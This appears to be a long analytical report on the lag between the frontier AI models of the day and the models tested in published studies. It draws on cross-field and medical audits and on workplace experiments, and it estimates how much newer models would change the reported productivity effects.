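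The first public version of the audit, from May 2026, attributed about a quarter of the gap to peer review. In the September version, Gringras and Salahshoor say that their data can't show this. To measure the effect of peer review, they would need to know when each team ran its test and when it submitted the paper, and they mostly know neither. Subtracting a typical review time, taken from other research, from the median gap isn't enough. The gap on the day of the test is also set before any referee sees the paper, so peer review can affect the estimate only if the assumed test date is wrong.

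Comparing journal papers with preprints does not solve this problem, because the two groups differ in much more than peer review. Journal papers have a median gap of 12.63 points, and arXiv preprints have one of 2.91. Many preprints come from computer scientists, who may find it easier to get and run new models, while medical and educational researchers rely more on journals. The median gap also differs by field, at 3.09 points in scientific reasoning and 12.63 in education. In addition, the audit assumes the same 180-day delay for preprints as for journal papers, although preprints usually go online within days of submission. It therefore probably dates many preprints' tests too early, which makes their gap look smaller than it was.

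### From one model to "AI"

Testing an old model does little harm if readers know that the model is old. The risk of misleading readers is greater in the 52.5% of abstracts that generalise from particular models to "AI".

That percentage is an estimate. A language model read all the abstracts and labelled each conclusion as general or specific. Gringras and Salahshoor compared its labels with those of two human readers and found that it missed about a quarter of the general claims but rarely labelled a specific claim as general, so they corrected the total upwards. The human readers didn't always agree with each other. The estimated share of abstracts that generalise would be 50.2% if one reader were the standard and 58.6% if the other were.

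General claims are also becoming more common. The odds that an abstract contains one rise by a factor of 1.23 with each year of publication, so a share of 50% would become about 55% a year later. The share also rose when human readers did the labelling instead of the language model. In the papers they labelled, it was 42.4% for 2022 to 2024 and 59.9% for 2025 and 2026. The gap to the frontier also grew over this period, so researchers were generalising more often from models that were further behind.

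A team that finds the same weakness in ten of the best models has some basis for a general claim about AI, but the audit counts that team the same way as one that tested a single cheap model. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore also counted the papers that combine several problems. In these papers, the main model was at least 12 points behind the frontier, and the abstract drew a general conclusion without comparing the model to human performance. The researchers also either didn't report whether they used reasoning or tools, or ran a basic set-up when a better one existed. Such papers make up 8.9% of those in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning. With a looser definition that requires either a general conclusion or a missing human comparison, instead of both, the share is 36.8%.

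Readers often can't check the details. Of the 3,052 full texts that the audit could compare with a list of the settings that mattered for the tested model, only 36 reported every setting. Most papers described their prompts, but few reported whether the model could use tools. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist to fix this.

### Negative conclusions don't come from older models

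The lag might make people pessimistic about AI because researchers test outdated models that fail, and their papers then report that AI can't do the job. If this were the main pattern, papers with negative conclusions would have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones.

Gringras and Salahshoor sorted papers' conclusions into positive, negative, mixed and neutral, and compared how far the tested models were behind the frontier, adjusting for field, year and journal. The models in negative papers were on average 0.29 points closer to the frontier than those in positive papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. Even a difference of 0.20 points is trivial next to the median gap of 10.45. Without the adjustment for journal, the models in negative papers were 0.77 points closer. Results within smaller groups of papers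 are mixed, so in some parts of the literature negative papers may have tested models further behind the frontier.

This is useful evidence because Gringras and Salahshoor had predicted the opposite before they ran the analysis, and they reported the result anyway. However, the labels for positive and negative conclusions were less reliable than their plan required. The result could also reflect researchers' choice of tasks. If researchers with newer models tend to set harder tasks, they could reach as many negative conclusions as those with older models, even though a newer model would have done better on any given task.

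The result is evidence against the idea that discouraging papers are discouraging because they tested older models than other papers did. It does not show that the lag is harmless, since a positive paper on an old model can also understate what AI can do. If GPT-4 passed an exam with 75% and the frontier model at the time would have scored 95%, the conclusion is favourable but the score is out of date. The audit also does not settle whether a better model would have changed any particular conclusion.

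### How far to trust the audit

Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, for nearly all the reading. They used it to select papers and extract the models tested, usually from the title and abstract alone, because they could get a readable full text for only about a quarter of the papers. Their budget was too small for people to read all 112,303 records, but they did check DeepSeek's work against human readers and other language models. Two people who read 177 papers independently agreed on the main model in only 72% of them, which was below the minimum Gringras and Salahshoor had set in advance. Their own plan required them to stop and revalidate the method with human readers. They disclose that they adopted a mechanical rule for choosing the main model instead.

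The search also missed papers whose titles don't mention a language model. Gringras and Salahshoor checked two large subject areas and estimate that they found about 60% of the relevant papers there from 2023 onwards. The missed papers they sampled tested, if anything, slightly older models, so a wider search probably wouldn't have narrowed the gap.

The larger problem for anyone interested in AI at work is that most papers in the collection are capability tests, in which researchers give a model a set of questions and mark the answers. Experiments with people are rare. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine that found only nineteen prospective randomised trials. Such trials may lag the frontier by a different amount than capability tests do, and the audit has no separate figure for studies of productivity.

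Field studies might show a different pattern. Researchers testing a model on exam questions can switch to a newer one in an afternoon, so they can often avoid using an old model. A workplace experiment usually has to keep the tool it started with. However, some of the best-known experiments, including Noy and Zhang's and the one at Boston Consulting Group, used models that were at the frontier when tested, so all of the lag in the published articles built up afterwards. For experiments like these, 10.45 points overestimates the gap at testing, but it may underestimate the gap at publication, given how long some of them took to reach a journal.

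## Do randomised trials test older models because they are slow?

Randomised trials in medicine test older models than most other medical studies do, but nobody has shown that this is because trials are slow. In a September 2026 audit comparing trials with other kinds of study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trial teams simply choose older models. Slow research would explain their data about equally well, and part of the difference may come from how trials describe their models. The cause matters because a team can pick a newer model much more easily than it can shorten a trial.

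### A lag that grows on its own

Bin Tareaf and colleagues collected 11,628 records on language models in healthcare from PubMed, the main index of medical research, for January 2023 to June 2026. Only 84 of them are randomised trials. A program searched each title and abstract for the names of 53 model families, such as GPT-4 or Claude, and a table compiled by hand supplied the release dates. For each paper,

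lag = quarter of publication − quarter of the newest release in any family the paper names.

"Newest release" here means the newest one available when the paper appeared, regardless of which version the researchers used. About half the records name a model family, which gave 5,775 lags. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in spring 2026.

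Some of that rise was inevitable. ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023, so hardly anyone could have tested an old chatbot. The lag for a model family also grows every quarter after the company stops updating it. In the table, GPT-3.5's last release was in early 2023, so a paper that names only GPT-3.5 has a lag of four quarters if it appears in early 2024 and eight if it appears in early 2025.

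To correct for this, Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated how the lag would have grown if researchers had kept testing the same mix of model families as in 2023. It would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter, reaching 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. The rate is below one because some families in the 2023 mix, including GPT-4, kept getting new releases. The lag actually grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter. Since 1 − 0.329/0.753 is about 0.56, moves to newer families offset 56% of this growth (95% confidence interval 50% to 65%), where 100% would have kept the lag constant.

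The lag grows under every assumption tested in the audit, but the rate is quite uncertain. Dating each family by its earliest release instead of its latest makes the lag grow twice as fast, at 0.673 quarters per quarter. On the other hand, the table contains no releases from 2026, so a paper from the spring of 2026 has a measured lag of at least two quarters even if it tested a model released that spring.

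### Trials against other designs

After adjusting for publication date, the audit found that the median randomised trial tested a model about 14 months older than the median for other empirical studies (4.62 quarters, 95% confidence interval 3.62 to 5.63). Preprints tested models 1.13 quarters newer.

The difference in median lag is larger than the difference in mean lag, which is only 1.57 quarters and isn't statistically significant after correcting for the comparison of seven designs. The medians probably differ more because the papers form two clusters. Those on GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT have a median lag of eight quarters, while those on GPT-4, Claude or Gemini have a median of one. If slightly more than half of the trials are in the older-model cluster, the median trial is in it too.

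Of the 58 trials that name a model, 62% tested a family that Bin Tareaf and colleagues class as discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints. They count a family as discontinued if it had no new release from 2024 onwards, even if people could still use it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as available until October 2026.

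That leaves 22 trials that named a model family still receiving updates. Among papers on such families, the lag differed by 0.02 quarters, or about two days, between trials and other empirical studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that if slowness caused the lag, trials of GPT-4 would lag too, and they don't. They therefore call the distance between trials and current technology "a consequence of what rigorous work chooses to evaluate".

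### Why a slow trial can look current

The formula can't detect a slow trial of GPT-4, which is a problem for this argument. All papers that appear in the same quarter and name only GPT-4 get the same lag, whether the researchers ran their test three months or two years earlier. The GPT-4 family also includes GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the date of its latest release keeps moving forward until the spring of 2025.

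Consider three invented studies, all published in November 2024. Each team used OpenAI's best model on the day it started.

| Study | Started | Model used | Actual age at publication, in quarters | Lag by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick comparison of models | August 2024 | GPT-4o | 2 | 2 |
| Trial A | February 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 8 | 7 |
| Trial B | April 2023 | GPT-4 | 7 | 2 |

The two trials tested older models only because they took more than a year and a half. Yet the formula puts trial A five quarters behind the quick study and on a discontinued model family, while it puts trial B level with the quick study. This is very close to the pattern in the real data, even though no team in the example chose an outdated model.

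Restricting the comparison to families that are still being updated hides much of the delay it is supposed to test for. Among papers published at the same time, the slowest trials started earliest, when GPT-3.5 was the obvious choice, so the restriction excludes many of them. The slow trials that remain are credited with versions released while they were under way.

The small number of trials is a lesser problem. Half of the 22 trials name GPT-4. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.50 to 0.55 quarters, is narrow for so few trials, but the formula allows little difference between papers in this group. Bin Tareaf and colleagues say that the result doesn't rule out an effect of slow research, but they still conclude that model selection accounts for the difference between designs, which is more than this comparison can show.

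### When a trial says only "ChatGPT"

The gap may also be partly due to measurement error. Like the cross-field audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, the medical audit counts the bare word "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5. This probably affects trials more than other papers, because trials describe their models less precisely. Only 50% of the trials that name a model give a version, access date or similar detail in the title or abstract, compared with 83% of comparative evaluations. The audit would count a trial that ran GPT-4o in 2025 and called it "ChatGPT" among the 62%.

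The lag that the formula gives a trial can depend heavily on the wording of the abstract. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. The ChatGPT group mostly used GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and the article came out in April 2026, so the model was eight quarters old. Because the abstract mentions GPT-4o in brackets, the formula would treat the trial as a test of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released after the last participants had finished, and give a lag of four quarters. If the abstract said only "ChatGPT", the lag would be 13 quarters.

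The 62% is about 36 trials. Reading the articles would show how many of them really used GPT-3.5, although some won't name the version. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports of medical trials and found that 23% fully reported the version. The standard was strict. A full report also had to cover points such as whether the version changed during the trial, so a report that gave only "GPT-4" would meet it in part.

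Even a correct model family name can refer to quite different models. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, a critique of a review of language models in mental health care, Zhang (2026) points out that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. The reviewers agreed in *Authors' Reply* (Johnson, Leung and Chan, 2026) that the label "GPT-4" can hide such differences, and noted that some of the studies they reviewed didn't report an exact version or test date.

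### Evidence for slowness, evidence for choice

A model can be retired before a study that tested it is published. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and Wolfrath and colleagues found that 57 of the 172 biomedical papers that used it came out after that. The researchers presumably ran their tests while the model was still available, so it was retired while they were writing up or waiting for publication. Across all the models in that study, though, only 2.9% of mentions were of a model that its maker had already retired when the paper appeared. Most of these papers probably aren't trials, but trials take longer, which leaves more time for a model to be retired before the results are published.

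There is also some evidence that teams choose older models. Because GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed available for a long time, a team could start a trial with it years after better models came out. Observational studies, which follow patients or users without assigning them to groups, showed no clear lag relative to other empirical studies. They might be expected to lag too if following real patients slowed research, but this isn't strong evidence because many observational studies use existing records and can be quick.

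The most recent trials may offer the best test. Bin Tareaf and colleagues say that a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication. At that pace, a trial published in spring 2026 was designed in spring 2024 or later, when GPT-4 had been out for at least a year. If the trial actually used GPT-3.5, the team chose a model that was already old when they designed it. The audit's public data list the publication quarter, study design and model families for every record, so anyone could count these trials, though they would have to check the "ChatGPT" ones by hand.

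### Splitting the lag at the start date

With a start date and an exact version for each trial, the lag splits into two parts:

lag = (start − model release) + (publication − start).

The first part mostly reflects the choice of model, but it can also include delay, because a team may spend months after choosing a model building a tool around it or waiting for ethics approval. The second part is the time the research took.

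Trial registries could supply many of the start dates. *Large Language Models in Medical Diagnostics*, a scoping review, found 23 relevant trials on the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov in March 2025. Ten used ChatGPT or a variant, and none had reported results. Researchers could follow these trials to publication and see how old each model was at the start and at the end. They would probably still have to ask some teams for the exact model version.

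Kuta and colleagues registered their trial on 29 November 2024 and began recruiting around then, when GPT-4o was six months old and was the model that free users of ChatGPT got first. Another 17 months passed before publication. Most of the lag therefore built up after the trial began, and the team could hardly have picked a more current version of free ChatGPT.

The lag in a trial at Kenyan clinics is harder to divide into parts. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and published in June 2026. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not significant after adjustment, but clinicians with the AI wrote better notes and treatment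 plans.

GPT-4o was originally released in May 2024, 11 months before the Kenyan trial started, and the article was published 14 months after the start. But the article describes the model as the "May 2025 release", which is later than the first enrolments. This could be an error for May 2024, or the clinics may have switched versions soon after the trial started, in which case nearly all of the lag built up during and after the trial. Although the article is unusually detailed and even gives the model's settings, how much of the lag came before the trial still depends on this one ambiguous date. The medical audit would have excluded this trial because the trial's abstract doesn't name a model.

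### From medical trials to workplace experiments

Most medical trials of generative AI don't study people doing their jobs. Patients or other laypeople were the main users in 51% of the reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed, and clinicians were in 31%. Nearly a quarter of the reports used written cases or standardised scenarios instead of real patients. One of these, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested clinicians. The 12 reports on paperwork and administration are the closest to office work.

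The lag in the workplace experiments with known dates can be split in the same way as in the two medical trials. The table gives the times in months, using the journal article's publication date except for Peng and colleagues, who published only a preprint.

| Study | Model's age at the start | Start to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Kuta and colleagues, mental health | 6 | 17 |
| Agweyu and colleagues, primary care | 11 | 14 |
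| Noy and Zhang, writing | 2 | 6 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer support | 2 | 57 |
| Cui and colleagues, programming | 3 or 15 | At least 33 |
| Peng and colleagues, programming | 11 | 9 |

In five of the six studies, more of the lag built up after the study began than before. In the exception, Peng and colleagues tested Copilot while it was still in preview, so the model's age doesn't mean that they passed over a newer version. Six studies are too few to represent the field, but they give little evidence that workplace researchers habitually start with outdated models, so the medical audit's explanation probably doesn't apply to workplace studies.

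In a company, the employer may pick the tool, as in the Copilot trials. Medical teams can face a similar constraint when they build their own systems. In 43% of the reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed, the trial used a customised system, such as one that looks up answers in a set of medical documents. To switch such a system to a newer model, a team may have to repeat much of the work of building and checking it, whereas a team that asks people to open ChatGPT gets whatever model OpenAI is running that day.

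## How much would a newer model have changed the result?

A model one year newer would probably have cut the time people spent on a task by about 8%, and it may not have improved the quality of their work. Both estimates come mostly from one experiment on short office tasks with a chatbot, and the 8% is less certain than it looks.

### When a lag matters

An old model makes a result out of date only if the measured effect grows as models improve. Roughly,

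error from the lag = growth of the effect per year of model progress × years of progress missed.

Suppose a trial finds that AI saves accountants 20% of their time, and the model it tested is two years old. If each year of progress adds 5 percentage points to the saving, a current model would save them 30%, and the trial's figure is 10 points too low. But if accountants spend most of their remaining time on the phone to clients, a better model might add nothing, and 20% would still be right.

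We can't tell from the capability gap alone which case applies, because we also need to know how much of a model's improvement reaches its users.

### Why chance should decide who gets which model

The effect of a newer model is hard to isolate by comparing a company before and after it upgrades, because other things change at the same time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Three stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, came out during that time and may have contributed to the increase.

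However, the developers were also using AI far more. Spending per developer on Claude Code, one of their tools, rose about twentyfold in nine months. To see whether they could separate the effect of new models from that of heavier use, He and colleagues added a fake release to their analysis, dated August 2025, when no new model came out. It seemed to raise output as much as the real releases did. Their method was evidently picking up the general rise in AI use, so they concluded that they couldn't attribute the gain to particular models. They doubt that better records of who used which model would have helped much, because developers took up each release over several months while their own use was growing.

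An experiment avoids this problem if it randomly assigns some people an older model and others a newer one, and has them all do the same tasks in the same weeks. Employers have little reason to give half their staff an outdated tool, which may be why such experiments have recruited people from outside and given them set tasks.

### Thirteen models, one experiment

The most useful of these experiments for office work is *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025). Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part, most recruited through the online platform Prolific. About 90% of applicants failed the screening. Each participant got one of 13 models or, in the control group, no AI.

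The nine tasks took about 26 minutes on average. In one task, a manager had to correct a junior analyst's report on whether to open a textile factory in Greece, using two reports from the International Monetary Fund. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or higher, so they had a reason to work quickly and well.

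Merali then compared the time people took with the release date of their model.

| Tasks | Time saved per year of model progress | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 8% | Yes (p ≈ 0.04) |
| Analytical tasks, such as interpreting a statistical test | 10.7% | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Tasks needing other tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it | 4.8% | No |

The standard error on the 8% estimate implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 15% a year, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no improvement to very fast improvement.

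The contrast between the two kinds of task is weaker than the table suggests. Merali describes the rates as significantly different, but the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. It also nearly disappears after adjustment for participants' backgrounds, such as their skills and familiarity with AI. The adjusted saving is almost 10% a year on tool tasks and just over 10% on analytical ones, though the figure for tool tasks still can't be distinguished from zero. This experiment therefore doesn't show that newer models help less with tool tasks.

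### Where the control group sits

A more serious problem is that the analysis treats people who had no AI as if they had a model from November 2022. Merali records each model's release date as the number of months after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and gives the control group a value of zero. This affects about a third of the data, which came from the control group.

To see why, imagine three equally large groups in which the newer model is no better than the older one.

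| Group | Month of release | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 30 minutes |
| Older model | 10 | 27 minutes |
| Newer model | 30 | 27 minutes |

A straight line through these points slopes down by about one minute a year. All of the saving comes from having AI at all, but the slope makes it look as if model progress saves time. All of the paper's regressions on release date include the control group, so we don't know how much of the 8% comes from this effect.

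The results for quality suggest that a newer model could have made a large difference. On analytical tasks, grades rise by about 0.4 points per year of model progress when the data include the control group, and the trend is highly significant. But among AI users alone, grades don't rise with the amount of calculation used to train the model (its training compute). Compute and release date are closely related, though not the same, so including the control group is the most likely reason why the two results differ.

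The comparison among AI users is less clear for time. Ten times as much training compute was associated with about 6% less time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% less to 6% more (p ≈ 0.31). Compute grew about sixfold a year over this period, which would make the saving just under 5% a year. This figure has its own bias because it can miss some of the improvement in newer models, which are often better than older ones trained with the same compute.

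Merali attributes 56% of the yearly time saving to extra compute and the remaining 44% to better methods of building models. That split deserves little weight because the 44% comes from subtracting an estimate for AI users from an estimate that includes the control group, so it may partly reflect the benefit of having any AI.

A saving of 5% to 8% a year is a reasonable reading of the evidence, which does not rule out zero. The calculations below use 8% because it is the paper's main estimate, but that figure is more likely to be too high than too low for this kind of work.

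### Better models, the same grades

Merali also had 11 of the models do the analytical tasks alone, and graders marked the quality of their answers by the same standard. The models' grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. The best models averaged above 6 out of 7, while people without AI averaged 3.52.

People working with a model scored about 4.35 on average, with no visible difference between models. They improved on the answers of the weaker models, which scored around 3.5 on their own, but worsened the answers of the strongest models, which scored between 5 and 6 on their own.

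Only about 25 people used each model, so the study could have missed a small upward trend. But the upper limit of the confidence interval for people with AI is a rise of 0.27 points per tenfold increase in compute, well below the 0.51 points for the models alone. Much of the models' improvement therefore didn't carry over to the finished work.

It isn't clear why. Merali suggests that people settle for a certain standard and pull the model's draft towards their own level. The pay may have encouraged this, since a grade of 7 earned no more than a 5. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the average grade of 4.35 was below the level at which the bonus began. Many people with the strongest models could have earned more by handing in the model's answer unchanged. Perhaps they couldn't tell how good it was, or asked the model for help with only part of the task.

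If this result holds more widely, the lag matters little in studies that measure the quality of assisted work. A trial that gave consultants a two-year-old model would have produced about the same grades with a new one, so a reader could use its result without correction. The lag would matter much more in a study of what AI produces by itself.

Other evidence on AI working alone supports this. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers, who judged how 41 models answered realistic text-based tasks from the workers' own occupations. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of frontier models rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. A study of models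 working alone in early 2024 would therefore have been noticeably out of date within eighteen months.

### Translators and programmers

Quality did improve with better models in an earlier experiment, reported in a paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024). Merali gave 300 professional translators one of 13 models or no AI. They completed 1,800 tasks of about ten minutes each, translating short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Tenfold more training compute cut the time they took by 12.3% and raised their grades by 0.25 points out of 7, or 0.18 standard deviations.

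So the plateau doesn't occur every time people work with AI. The translators may have had more reason to keep a good draft because they had to reach a 6 to earn their bonus. They could probably also judge a translation more easily than a consultant can judge a market analysis. There isn't much evidence yet for either explanation.

The average time saved in the translation experiment also hides large differences between translators. Tenfold more compute saved 21.1% of the time for those who had been slow on a first task without AI, but only 4.9% for those who had been fast. At least for translation, using an old model would therefore make a study of novices more out of date than a study of experts.

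For programming, the closest equivalent is *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 243 people, mostly computer science students, solved short coding problems for 35 minutes, either without AI or with one of seven models. Some models suggested code as people typed, and others answered questions in a chat window.

People without AI needed 400 seconds per problem on average. The weakest models, from the CodeLlama-7b family, didn't help, while the larger CodeLlama-34b models saved 64 seconds and GPT-3.5 saved 78. Beyond that point, models with better benchmark scores saved little more time. In the chat window, GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b on a standard coding benchmark, but its users were only 8.3% faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

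Mozannar and colleagues also found no significant difference in speed between people using GPT-4o and those using GPT-3.5, although GPT-4o scores more than 12 points higher on Epoch AI's index. This comparison is the weakest in the study, because they added the GPT-4o group after the model's release instead of assigning people to it at random. Each group also had only about 25 to 35 people. The problems were easy enough for an experienced programmer to solve in under 20 minutes, and a stronger model might make a bigger difference on harder ones.

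### What a two-year-old model costs

Suppose a task takes 15 minutes with the model in a published study. If each year of model progress saves 8%, the same task takes

15 × 0.92² ≈ 12.7 minutes

with a model two years newer. The uncertainty in the 8% gives a range from about 11 minutes to just under 15. The next table shows other lags, and the separate rates for analytical and tool tasks.

| Model newer by | At 8% a year | At 10.7% (analytical tasks) | At 4.8% (tool tasks) |
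|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14.4 minutes | 14.2 | 14.6 |
| 1 year | 13.8 | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| 2 years | 12.7 | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| 3 years | 11.7 | 10.7 | 12.9 |

Whether 2.3 minutes is a lot depends on what the study found. Suppose a task takes 20 minutes without AI and the study found a saving of 25%. The newer model would save about 37%, so the published result would correctly show that AI helps but miss about a third of the current benefit. If the study instead found no saving, a model two years newer would save about 15%, and the conclusion would change from "AI doesn't help" to "AI helps a bit".

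At this rate, about two years of progress would cancel out the 19% slowdown that METR measured among experienced developers using early-2025 tools. Repeating the experiment with newer tools would be a much better test than this arithmetic.

For a typical lag, the correction is small. The median paper in the *Frontier Lag* audit tested a model about nine months behind the frontier. At 8% a year, the correction for that lag is about 6% of the time a task takes, which is less than the uncertainty in most of the individual experiments. The correction is important for studies with the longest lags, such as those published in a journal three or more years after the model's release.

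In the 2024 paper, Merali tried a different correction and applied it to two well-known experiments, Noy and Zhang's on writing and Brynjolfsson and colleagues' on customer support. Merali first estimated how much of the benefit of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model in the translation experiment, translators would get from a model the size of the one in each older study. For customer support, the share was 54.9%, so the published gain of 14% would become 14 ÷ 0.549, or 25.5%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For writing, the share was 72.8%, so a gain of 40% would become 54.9%.

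By this estimate, a newer model would have nearly doubled the gain in customer support. The method assumes that benefits grow with model size in the same proportion in every kind of work as in translation. Merali argues that this is cautious, because translation is unusually exposed to AI. But in the later experiment, tenfold more compute didn't raise office workers' grades and saved them only about half as much time as it saved translators, so the corrected figures are best read as a guess.

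### Do studies of newer models find larger effects?

If newer models help people more, pooled results from many studies should eventually show it. A meta-analysis by Coupé and Wu, from the University of Canterbury, found an average gain of about 17%. One correction for publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more readily than null ones, lowers that gain to 7.4%, while another leaves it at about 17%.

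An improvement of 8% a year is large by comparison. If the whole 17% were a gain in speed and models improved speed at 8% a year in every kind of work, the same studies would find a gain of about 38% with models two years newer. A trend that strong should be visible in the literature.

Coupé and Wu compared ChatGPT with all other tools. The estimated gain was 2.8 percentage points lower for ChatGPT, but the difference was not significant. They didn't test the effect of model age, and this comparison can't measure it because both groups mix older and newer models.

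In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled 16 estimates from 14 studies of AI help with programming, published from 2022 to 2025. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations. To look for a trend over time, they added the studies one at a time in order of publication and found that the average stayed about the same. They suggest that model capability may not be the main driver of productivity gains.

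That is possible, but the test could easily miss an improvement, because each new study changes a running average only slightly. If ten studies find an effect of 0.3 and the next two find 0.6, the average rises only to 0.35. The order of publication is also a poor guide to the age of the models. GitHub Copilot was the tool in six of the 14 studies, and some Copilot trials were published years after they were run, so a paper from 2025 may describe a tool from 2022.

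The studies also differ in ways that affect the result more than the model does. Maier and colleagues found an average effect of 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The setting explained about 36% of the variation between studies. If researchers moved from the laboratory into companies while models improved, the smaller effects in companies could cancel out the gains from better models, as in this invented example.

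| Year | Laboratory studies | Company studies | Average of all studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3, each with an effect of 0.7 | 1, with an effect of 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 2025 | 1, with an effect of 0.9 | 3, each with an effect of 0.3 | 0.45 |

The effect grew by 0.2 in both settings, but the overall average fell by 0.1. The average could also rise without any improvement in the models if later studies used easier tasks or less experienced people.

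Comparing results across models is even harder when researchers choose tasks to suit the model, as Wiles and colleagues did with GPT-4. A team that writes harder problems for a stronger model might measure the same gain as an earlier study, even though people can now do things with AI that they couldn't do before.

The same caution applies to evidence in favour of newer models. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a study of newer tools that found larger gains in quality than earlier studies of GPT-4 had. This could be a counterexample to the plateau at 4.35, or the studies may have used different tasks.

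In principle, a meta-analysis could record the exact model used in each study and compare effects by the model's release date, adjusting for setting, task and experience. The 16 estimates for programming are far too few for this. The Canterbury collection is larger, but for many of its papers someone would have to work out which model "ChatGPT" meant.

### Chatbots, short tasks and new users

The experiments that assigned models at random share some limits, most of which would make newer models look less useful than they are. In the 2025 experiment, participants could only exchange text with a chatbot that had little access to other tools, so even someone with the newest model had to make slides by hand. Merali warns that the design may underestimate what current models can do, especially on tasks that need tools.

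None of the participants used an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as editing files, running a program and correcting its errors. Much of the progress since 2025 has been in this kind of work. The 8% yearly gain was measured with chatbots, so it doesn't measure how much time people save when they hand over the whole task, which could be far more. Extending the 8% many years ahead, as Merali does in a projection for the US economy, is also risky.

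The tasks were also short, taking 20 to 60 minutes in the office experiment and about ten minutes in the translation experiment. This may matter less than it seems, because Mertens and colleagues found that newer models had improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. However, they studied models working alone, not people working with AI.

Finally, participants had only a practice attempt to get used to their model. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output was about 1.5 times its pre-AI level three months after they started using AI and about twice its pre-AI level after nine months. Some of this growth may be due to new models released in the meantime. But if people need months to learn what a stronger model can do, a half-hour experiment will miss part of the difference between an old model and a new one.

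## What happened when the same experiment was repeated with newer tools?

In early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced developers down, and by the end of that year newer tools had probably begun to speed them up. METR, which ran both experiments, doesn't trust the size of the change because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, as the experiment required for half their tasks. Results below are changes in task completion time, so a minus sign means developers finished sooner with AI.

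### The first round

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiment. The researchers recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

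Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. A few early tasks were assigned by a different lottery, which made no difference to the result. Defining the tasks in advance matters because AI can inflate measures of output, for instance when developers split one job into several smaller ones. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. On the others, they could not use generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked, including time spent on changes after a colleague reviewed the code.

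The developers used current tools, and most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI that can search files, edit them and run commands. In 44 recordings of tasks done with AI, developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode on 25%, the same model without that mode on 34%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, developers finished most of the tasks in February and March, and METR published in July, for a vintage lag of about five months. Among the workplace experiments dated earlier, only Noy and Zhang's draft had a shorter lag.

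The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect from

log(time) = α + β·AI + δ·log(forecast time without AI) + error,

where AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed it and 0 if not. The change in task time is then e^β − 1. The forecast is in the equation to adjust for difficulty. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, so the raw averages differ by 34%, while the adjusted estimate is 19%.

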